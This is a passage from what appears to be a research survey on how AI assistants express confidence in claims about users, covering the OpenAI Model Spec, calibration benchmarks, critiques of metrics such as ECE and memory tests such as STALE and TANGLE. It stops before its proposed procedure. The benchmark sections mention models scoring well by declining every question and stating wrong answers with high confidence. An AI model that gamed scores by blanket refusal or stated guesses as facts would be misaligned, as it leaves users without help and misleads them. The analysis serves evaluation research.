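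Words can explain why the assistant is unsure, which a number can't. For example, "You said you might move it" tells the user what to check. Words are also easier to fit into an answer with several claims. Three percentages in one sentence about a trip would be tiring to read, and most of them wouldn't affect what the user does.

None of these three experiments compared percentages with hedging words, so for now choosing between them rests on these arguments. A sensible compromise is to store the number, use it to decide how to phrase the claim, and show it only when the user asks. For example, the assistant could state claims above 95% plainly, use "probably" from 70% to 95%, and begin with "I'm not sure, but" below 70%. The developer can then check how accurate the claims in each band are and how readers interpret each phrase. The top band hides the difference between 96% and 99.9%, so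 this approach doesn't suit a claim about an allergy, where the assistant should ask the user instead.

Users may ignore both numbers and words. The PaperTrail result is some evidence for this, since people became more suspicious but kept using the text. But scientific claims are hard to check, while a user can often check a claim about himself from memory or by opening one email. He may therefore be more willing to act on a warning about his flight than a busy researcher is to act on one about a paper. No result here tests this directly. Łajewska and Balog asked people which answer they trusted, not what they would do with it, and Monteiro and colleagues studied people whose task was to examine the claims.

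Until someone measures this in everyday use, a developer should assume that users will miss many warnings, especially if every answer contains one. A hedge can reduce the harm from a poor restaurant suggestion, but it is too weak a safeguard for a payment or a booking that the user can't cancel. Some of Monteiro's participants wanted to approve each action an outside tool took based on an inference, but the researchers warn that asking for permission every time could become too burdensome.

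### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a major revision of its Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, in the revision OpenAI asks models to be transparent about what they know and what they don't.

It also covers assumptions about the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them. An answer might begin, "I've put predictable hours first because you've said they matter to you." This is close to the label in the travel example and doesn't need a percentage.

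In another example, a user has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask one simple question and place the order if he confirms. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the instruction doesn't cover that order.

These examples are fairly easy because the user has stated the preference. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A case would be harder if the assistant had inferred a preference for predictable hours from two complaints about a late shift. The assistant would then have to show both that it had used the preference and that the preference was inferred.

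How firmly a model must follow a rule depends on the rule's rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version, while "Do not lie" ranked higher, as a user-level rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user must give an explicit instruction to override a user-level default, but context alone can change a guideline. Under the 2025 ranking, a model could reasonably express less doubt to a user who seemed to prefer short answers, even if he had never asked it to leave out warnings. If the answer were about his flight, a warning that it might be wrong would matter more than brevity.

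OpenAI added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits" on 18 August 2026, along with guidance on false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The guidance on premises could matter when a user asks what time his flight leaves on 14 May after moving it to 21 May. An assistant that just gives the old time has accepted a false premise, and a confidence figure beside the time would not reveal the mistake.

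Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a written constitution for its Claude models. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes how Anthropic assessed one model, Claude Mythos Preview, against the constitution. The assessment treats calibration as part of honesty, along with truthfulness and not deceiving people. It describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. On this view, an assistant that states a weak inference as plainly as a fact is being dishonest, even if the inference turns out to be right.

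Both companies' documents describe how they want a model to behave, which isn't always how it behaves in use. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that expressing calibrated uncertainty is one of the behaviors that may need their own training methods. The Model Spec also applies only to the model, not to product features such as memory, so it doesn't cover cases where the memory system supplies an inference without labeling it as one.

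Showing the basis for a claim can also conflict with privacy. Clubic gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant. She now wants to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the model should mention only dietary restrictions in the message. The assistant should let her see what it relied on, but keep the sources and labels out of the text she sends.

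## Benchmarks of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to express appropriate uncertainty. Outsiders can test this by asking a model questions with known answers. A benchmark of this kind collects an answer and a confidence figure for each question, marks the answer right or wrong, and compares the confidence figures with the results using a measure such as expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. The designers' choices at each step can change which model looks best.

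### ConfidenceBench, step by step

For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They published the results in July 2026 but kept the questions private, so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. There are 50 questions of each of four types:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
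- mathematics in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

The researchers prompted each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, given as a whole number, and told it that 25 means guessing at random among the four options. Grading is easy because each answer is a single letter. If a model refused or gave an unreadable answer, the researchers assigned it a random letter and a confidence of 25%. Leaving refusals out would have favored models that refuse the hardest questions.

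Each model answered every question three times. The last column of the table shows the approximate Brier score each model would have received if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
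| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
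| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate. But their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, and each model's score varied between runs by more than the gap between the two. They differ more in the last column, where Opus improves on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040. Gemini's score therefore depends more on accuracy and less on stated confidence than Opus's does.

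Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. This is not as bad as it sounds, because a random guesser is wrong three-quarters of the time, which makes the guesser's results easier to predict than those of a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but it scored comfortably better than it would have by always stating its average accuracy, and most people would prefer its answers to random ones. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by always stating its average accuracy. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%.

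The human volunteer had the lowest ECE, but this was one person with internet access and a minute for each question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

On the unknowable questions, the best models gave about 25% confidence but were right much more often, which the paper describes as underconfidence. If the questions were truly unknowable and the four options equally plausible, 25% would have been the correct confidence. The results suggest that some answers were easier to guess than the researchers intended. The prompt also includes the confidence figure to give for a guess. A personal assistant estimating whether its user likes jazz would not have that figure or a list of four options.

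How refusals are scored also matters, because scoring them at 25% treats a refusal over copyright as an expression of doubt. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unreadable answer 18.7% of the time. Across all the models, most refusals were on word lookup, and most of those were about copyright.

### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026). Overall, the models gave their answers 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on the questions.

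| Question set | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Rating supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

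These models' confidence varies less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. A developer who tested the models only on reading comprehension would conclude that they were underconfident.

The six sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies. The model also states its confidence that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Nobody has to wait for the man to die, because official US life tables give the probability that the guess is close enough:

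P(within range) = sum, over each age in the range, of P(he reaches that age) × P(he dies at that age, if he reaches it)

When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

The study compared five reasoning models with six chat models. The two groups guessed ages about equally well, scoring 54.2% and 52.8% when the best possible score was 56.8%. But the reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Their confidence also followed the true probabilities much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, hardly lowered its confidence as the questions got harder.

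Some of this advantage may come from memory. Another model checked the answers for signs of memorized values from the life tables. It found strong signs in about half of GPT-o3's answers and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7's results are better evidence for reasoning, because only one of its 751 answers showed strong signs and its ECE was still 0.040.

But reasoning didn't help on every dataset. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer that the researchers supply. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the five reasoning models, had the largest error of any model on that set. Its confidence averaged 96% on answers that were right 52% of the time.

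The prompt may have contributed to this by presenting the supplied answer as the model's own earlier answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A developer who asks a model to rate a stored claim about a user should therefore test whether the rating changes when the prompt attributes the claim to someone else.

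Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it excludes hedging, which an assistant's developer may want to measure.

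### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created with nearly 1,000 experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers that another model, o3-mini, checks against the answer key. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark ranks models by accuracy and also reports a calibration error based on their stated confidence.

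This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In the twenty-claim example, the two bins had gaps of 0.20 and zero, so the ECE was 0.10. The root mean square is √(½ × 0.20²), or about 0.14. The leaderboard shows the error in percentage points.

On 24 November 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two were almost equally accurate, at 46.50% and 46.44%, but had calibration errors of 20 and 51. Even the lowest of these errors is large, although all three are much lower than those at the benchmark's launch, when every model had an error above 80 and an accuracy below 10%.

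Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the error of 51, had an ECE of only 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 there and an error of 46 here. The use of different measures can't explain this gap, because a model with an ECE of 0.069 can have a root mean square error of at most 26 points with the same bins.

A likelier explanation is how the questions were chosen. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several leading models got it wrong, so the set overrepresents questions that models get wrong, including those they get wrong with high confidence. Calibration error on this set is a poor estimate of calibration error on ordinary questions.

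Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measured calibration error. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If the key were wrong for one question in ten, a model that was always right and always certain would appear 10 points overconfident. Scale Labs points to a corrected version, released on 17 September 2026, for use once models reach the highest score that the original's mistakes allow.

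### Declining as a sign of confidence

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures something slightly different. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The prompt doesn't ask for a confidence figure. It tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts each response into one of four categories, and the main score is

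100 × (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + partly right + declined)

The grader can affect the result. Jackson and colleagues tried several models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human graders. The category "partly right" protects models from a penalty for imprecision. If the correct figure is 24.8, an answer of 25 counts as partly right, but ECE and the Brier score in their usual form would require the grader to mark it right or wrong.

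AA-Omniscience v1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. On 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page showed a different leader on each of three measures. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best main score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right.

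Fable got 68% right and scored 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's figures, including a hallucination rate of 11%, imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. In the main score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Fable would be more useful than Carbon if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. A user might prefer Fable's behavior for restaurant suggestions, but would almost certainly prefer Carbon's for questions about medication.

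A model can also score well by declining to answer. In 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36. In June 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was a small one, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. This means that when it didn't give a correct answer, it nearly always declined or was partly right. The rate doesn't measure how many questions it answered correctly.

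Developers seldom report whether their models' stated confidence matches accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how training on human feedback affected calibration, but that reports on later releases did not. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic says that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

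A net score can hide a large change in how often a model is wrong. If one model got 60% right and 10% wrong and its successor got 63% right and 14% wrong, the net score would fall by one point, from 50 to 49, while wrong answers rose by 40%. A developer replacing the model behind an assistant should compare right and wrong answers separately.

### Criticisms of ECE, and the replies

Besides depending on bins, ECE handles rare errors poorly. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out in *Beyond ECE* that it treats a gap of five percentage points between confidence and accuracy the same at any level of confidence. With five points of overconfidence, 50% of claims made at 55% confidence are wrong instead of 45%, while 10% of those made at 95% confidence are wrong instead of 5%, which is twice as many errors as a user would expect.

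They propose a measure called the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which gives each wrong claim a weight that grows with its confidence:

CSR = (1/N) × sum, over the wrong claims, of 1/(1 − confidence)

Here *N* is the total number of claims. A calibrated system should score about 1, and a higher value suggests overconfidence. The first assistant in the worked case had three wrong claims at 90% and four at 60%, so its CSR is (3 × 10 + 4 × 2.5)/20 = 2. A calibrated assistant would be expected to make those errors in twice as many claims.

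CSR differs most from ECE when confidence is near 100%. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims about allergies, each with 99.99% confidence, and one is wrong. Its ECE is 0.0009, which looks excellent, but its CSR is 10 because the error rate is ten times what the confidence implies.

However, one error is weak evidence. Even if 99.99% were the right figure, 1,000 claims would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one error. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use a normal distribution to convert CSR into a "risk probability", which is 99.8% in this case and greatly overstates the evidence. They acknowledge that the approximation is poor for small samples, but here it fails even with 1,000 claims because errors are so rare.

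CSR also doesn't work for a confidence of exactly 100%, because it would require dividing by zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence for most of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests, so a developer would first have to cap its confidence below 100%, and the choice of cap would affect the result.

CSR doesn't measure whether confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the total confidence placed in right claims divided by the total placed in all claims. In the worked case this is (7 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.6)/15 = 0.66, barely above the plain accuracy of 0.65. This small difference, like the AUROC of 0.55, shows that the assistant's confidence was of little use for telling its right claims from its wrong ones.

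Smoothing, a more modest repair, estimates accuracy at each confidence level from claims with similar confidence, so the results don't depend on where bins begin and end. On ConfidenceBench, smoothing gave a calibration error of 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a larger difference than ffrench-Constant and colleagues found with ten bins, which gave 0.069 and 0.086.

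They use the Brier score as their main measure because it needs no bins and rewards a model for reporting its true confidence. But it also reflects accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by knowing more. ECE is easy to understand as the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy. It doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so both ConfidenceBench and Michael and colleagues also report average confidence minus average accuracy.

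Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept most of the criticisms but think the choice of metric is a smaller problem than the lack of calibration results. Most benchmarks already judge whether each answer is correct and could easily collect a confidence figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore want every leaderboard to add a calibration column now, and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in a paper. This seems right, since even an imperfect figure would have shown the difference between the two models with 46% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. For a personal assistant, a developer should also report the number of wrong claims at the highest confidence levels, because the average can hide them.

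### From public questions to claims about a user

These benchmarks mostly test what a model learned in training or can work out, and their answers are fixed, like the fifth word of a book chapter. Facts about a user, such as an address, can change. A claim about a user also depends on whether the assistant found the right email and whether that email is about the user and still current. A model could therefore be well calibrated when recalling text from Harry Potter and still be far too confident in an old delivery address.

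Of these benchmarks, LifeEval comes closest to testing claims about a person, but it tests what this report calls a guess. The model knows only someone's sex and minimum age, and the right confidence comes from a life table for the whole population. An assistant usually has some evidence about the individual and has to decide how far to move its estimate from the average. If the user has mentioned a serious illness, for example, the life table no longer gives the right answer. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can make that adjustment.

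The hard-easy effect, in which confidence is too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, may carry over to personal claims. If it does, an assistant will tend to be underconfident about flight times, which are usually easy to read from an email, and overconfident about motives, which are hard to infer. A single correction fitted to both would leave errors in each, which is another reason to check different types of claim separately.

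The benchmarks are less useful for predicting the size of those errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of about 7 points on one set of public questions and 46 on another, so neither figure is a reasonable estimate of its error on a user's emails.

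## Testing an assistant on claims about a person

To mark an assistant's claims about a person right or wrong, a tester has to know the truth about that person. Researchers usually solve this by inventing users. They make up facts about each one, generate chats or emails that contain those facts, let the assistant read them, and ask it questions. The invented facts serve as the answer key, so no real person has to supply one. But invented lives are tidier than real ones, so a system may do worse on a real mailbox than on the test.

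### Errors in storing and errors in answering

LongMemEval, a widely used test, has 500 questions about long chat histories. Some test abstention, where the right response is to say that the information isn't in the history. Agent Zero Memory's score of 95.60% combines every type of question, so it is weak evidence of how well the system abstains. If one question in twenty tested abstention, a system could make up answers to all of those and still score 95%. A developer choosing a memory system should ask for its abstention score separately.

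A wrong answer also doesn't show where the error began. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests three steps separately: extracting memories from a conversation, updating them, and answering questions from them. Its invented users talk to an assistant over a simulated 10 to 20 years. After each session, the researchers compare what the memory system has stored with a list of what it should have stored. These lists contain about 15,000 items, and the test includes 3,467 questions. It comes in two lengths, averaging about 1,500 and 2,600 turns of conversation per user.

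In one example, a user says that a recent fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their dislike of the birds, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the system stores the assistant's mistaken name, Mark.

Chen and colleagues found that memory systems tend to make errors while extracting and updating memories, and that these errors carry over into answers. This limits how useful a confidence figure can be if the model produces it while answering. If a stored entry clearly but falsely states that the user dislikes parrots, the model has no information at that point to suggest the entry is wrong. A developer should check the stored entries against the conversations as well as the answers themselves.

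### Memories that are no longer true

Users often don't say outright that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it. In some, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change to one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and the assistant has to infer that they can't cycle for now.

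The researchers hid each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation and tested the assistant in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact was still true, made a request that assumed it was (such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day), and made an ordinary request that depended on the change (such as a commuting plan for the week). The table shows the share of responses that passed, averaged over the two types of scenario.

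| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

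These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. As the first two columns show, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but usually went along with a request that took the same fact for granted. So an assistant that reports low confidence in a claim when asked directly may still act as if the claim were true.

The results for LightMem, a memory system, suggest why. For the direct questions, its searches found the newer message 77.5% of the time, so the evidence was usually available. But when that message first arrived, the old memory was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, and LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

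CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, searches more widely for old memories that a new conversation might affect, and has a language model decide whether each one is still active, out of date or unresolved. This helped most with requests that assumed an outdated fact. On ordinary requests, CUPMem did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but CUPMem was using a much weaker model.

STALE tests whether an assistant recognizes that something has changed, but not how sure it should be. In one scenario, a user accustomed to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The answer key treats the Portland memory as no longer valid, but the user could be on a long visit somewhere else. A calibrated assistant would become less confident about Portland without ruling it out, and might ask. The judge, another language model, checks whether the assistant recognizes the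 conflict and the user's new situation. It agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time, but they applied the same all-or-nothing standard.

### Facts the user never mentioned

An assistant also has to recognize when it has no evidence. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested this with 50 invented users, each with a 30-turn chat history and 12 questions. Half the questions were about facts in the history, such as the city where the user lives. The rest were about facts that Deng deliberately left out, such as whether the user ever mentioned a peanut allergy.

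Deng compared two ways of giving a small model, Qwen3-4B, access to a user's history. Retrieval searches the history and puts the five closest passages in the context window. Fine-tuning stores the information in a small set of extra weights trained on the history.

| Method | Right on facts present | Declined on facts absent |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to decline if the passages aren't relevant | 35.3% | 99.0% |
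| Fine-tuning | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning, with an instruction to decline | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 56.3% instead of 73.7% for fine-tuning, but the combined score in its results fits the higher figure.

The 99.0% on absent facts is less impressive than it looks, because an assistant that answered every question with "we haven't discussed that" would score 100%, and retrieval failed on almost two-thirds of the facts that were present. Fine-tuning without the instruction has the opposite problem, because the model gives a plausible answer whether or not the fact is present.

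Which method gets the higher overall score depends on the mix of questions. With equal numbers of present and absent facts, retrieval gets 67% right and plain fine-tuning 41%. If nine questions in ten are about present facts, retrieval gets 42% and fine-tuning 67%. The two methods score the same when about 70% of the questions are about present facts. Since the tester can choose the mix, there is good reason to publish both columns.

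Deng's allergy question also shows that an assistant has to word its refusals carefully. It can correctly say "You haven't mentioned a peanut allergy," but "You don't have a peanut allergy" would be a guess, and a dangerous one if the assistant is about to order food.

### Errors that look like answers

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) set the facts before generating the conversations. A program draws up each invented user's life, including when each fact starts and stops being true and whether the user states it in a chat or it arrives by email. A language model then turns this script into messages. Researchers more often generate the conversations first and extract the answers afterwards, which can introduce errors. Spencer cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 6.4% of the answer key for LoCoMo, the memory test mentioned earlier. A system that answered every LoCoMo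 question correctly might therefore score only about 93.6%, which is what Agent Zero Memory scored.

The longer of Spencer's two tests covers nine weeks in the lives of six users. It has 108 questions, which each system answered three times at each of three points in that period. The table compares the most and least accurate of the four memory systems. The most accurate combines a detailed store with a summary that a language model maintains. The least accurate searches for text with a similar meaning.

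| | Most accurate system | Least accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 972 | 972 |
| Right | 840 | 709 |
| Wrong, with a specific answer | 124 | 165 |
| Wrong, because it declined | 8 | 98 |
| Share of errors that were specific answers | 93.9% | 62.7% |

Spencer concludes that the best system almost never abstains when it is wrong, so its errors are confident ones that a user can't detect. That is true of its errors, but the counts don't show that it is less cautious than the other system, as the percentages suggest. It gave fewer wrong specific answers and fewer wrong refusals. Specific answers make up a high share of its errors mainly because it so rarely declined a question it should have answered. The table also counts only the refusals that the judge marked wrong. Declining is correct when the data contains no answer, and those refusals are included in the 840 right answers.

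Spencer separated refusals from specific answers by searching for phrases such as "don't know", so an answer that both hedges and makes a wrong claim counts as a refusal. Nobody has checked this method against human judgment.

The results also depend on which model judges the answers. When a second, stricter model marked the same answers, the two shares became 85.4% and 62.5%. Under that judge, wrong specifics made up almost the same proportion of all answers for both systems, 23.6% and 23.9%. The most accurate system's overall accuracy fell from 86.4% to 72.4%. If it had given every answer 86% confidence, it would have been well calibrated under the first judge and 14 points overconfident under the second. People should check a sample of a model judge's verdicts before relying on the calibration results.

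The length of the history also changed the ranking. A system that keeps a summary of limited size was the most accurate after three weeks, at 81.2%, but fell to 78.4% by week nine because it had discarded older material. A system that keeps everything as a network of linked facts improved from 75.9% to 90.4%. A test on a new account may therefore poorly predict an assistant's accuracy after a year of use.

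### REMORA's plan for scoring refusals

Wrong refusals and made-up answers do different kinds of harm, so a test should count them separately. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a voice assistant that records conversations with consent and answers questions about them. The intended users include people with memory loss, who would find it hard to notice a made-up answer.

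The test has 25 written conversations and 250 questions, of which 70 are about something nobody said. The protocol sorts each response by whether a supporting memory exists and whether the system answered. It reports two errors separately: answering without a supporting memory, and declining to answer when one exists.

Jawaid and colleagues have built this test but haven't reported any results from it. They have no figures yet for how well REMORA finds memories, keeps its answers to them, or declines to answer, or for how fast it responds. They do have a survey of 50 people, a pilot with 10 people who reported memory difficulties, and measurements of transcription errors. The pilot included a question about something the system had never recorded, but its results are general observations, for example that direct questions usually retrieved relevant memories.

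The unsupported questions may also be too easy. The researchers checked that none of them names a person or thing that appears in the conversation, so an unfamiliar name is a clue that the system should decline. Real users are more likely to ask, for example, what their doctor said about a drug when the recordings include the doctor but no mention of the drug.

Transcription errors make it harder to check claims against records. The speech recognizer got 5.7% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud and 12.3% on harder ones. Most errors replaced one word with another instead of leaving a gap, so a wrong transcript can still read well. Jawaid and colleagues suggest that a user who doubts an answer can read the transcript behind it, but a transcription error would appear there too, so the user would have to listen to the recording to catch it.

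### Conflicting memories, and a different meaning of calibration

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a test called TANGLE around such cases. It has 541 of them, about 40 invented people:

- In 193 cases, the right answer depends on a context the user hasn't given, such as who a message is for.
- In 121, the user keeps starting and stopping something, such as an exercise routine.
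- In 227, sources disagree. A written insurance policy may ask for one set of documents while someone has promised an exception by phone.

There is no single correct answer, so two language models grade each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, "confidence calibration", asking a useful question, and sticking to what the memories contain.

The confidence grade depends on whether the certainty of the wording matches the strength of the evidence. Conditional advice such as "if the exception still applies, you won't need the receipt" scores well. This is reasonable to grade, but it isn't calibration in the statistical sense, because a response can earn full marks without giving a probability and the test doesn't check what happened afterwards.

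When the researchers gave five models all the relevant memories, even the best averaged less than 15 out of 20. Habits that come and go were the hardest. The models averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for sticking to the memories but only 0.65 to 1.03 for confidence, depending on the judge. They described the user's false starts accurately and then recommended a fixed plan as if the current phase would last.

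Part of the difficulty arises earlier, when a memory system selects what to store. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, compared with 69.1% for Mem0 and 46.2% for MemOS. If the system keeps the insurance policy but loses the phone call, the model cannot detect that its evidence is disputed.

The grades are fairly rough. Two human annotators were within one point of each other on 85.8% of them, but two people choosing at random on a five-step scale would be that close 52% of the time.

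Yang and colleagues also tried having the model pick an action before writing its response, with options such as committing to an answer, asking, checking or suggesting a trial that the user can easily undo. This raised the confidence grade for all three models they tested. Some improvement was likely in any case, because the researchers told the models to use much the same caution that earns a high grade under the rubric.

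### What these tests leave unmeasured

| Test | What it scores |
|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Answers, including refusals |
| HaluMem | Stored memories, updates and answers |
| STALE | Whether a response reflects the user's current situation |
| Substrate Asymmetry | Answers about present facts and refusals about absent ones |
| Ground Truth First | Answers, with the wrong ones divided into specific answers and refusals |
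| TANGLE | Wording and choice of action |
| REMORA | Retrieval, support for answers, refusals and speed, all still to be measured |

None of these tests scores a stated probability, so none can produce an expected calibration error or a Brier score. Deng obtains the model's own probability that an answer is true, but uses it only to choose between retrieval and fine-tuning for each question. A small classifier given only the question made that choice better. Of the studies of personal claims covered so far, only the one on General User Models compared confidence scores with users' verdicts.

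Most of these tests could easily include probabilities. HaluMem already has about 15,000 items with known answers. If the memory system stored a confidence with each entry, HaluMem could measure calibration at the stage where many of the errors start.

### A procedure for a deployed assistant

Tests on invented users can show that one memory system handles outdated facts better than another. But a developer has to test claims about real, consenting users to learn whether the claims an assistant is "90% sure" of are right 90% of the time for the people who use a particular product. The following procedure combines the useful parts of these tests.

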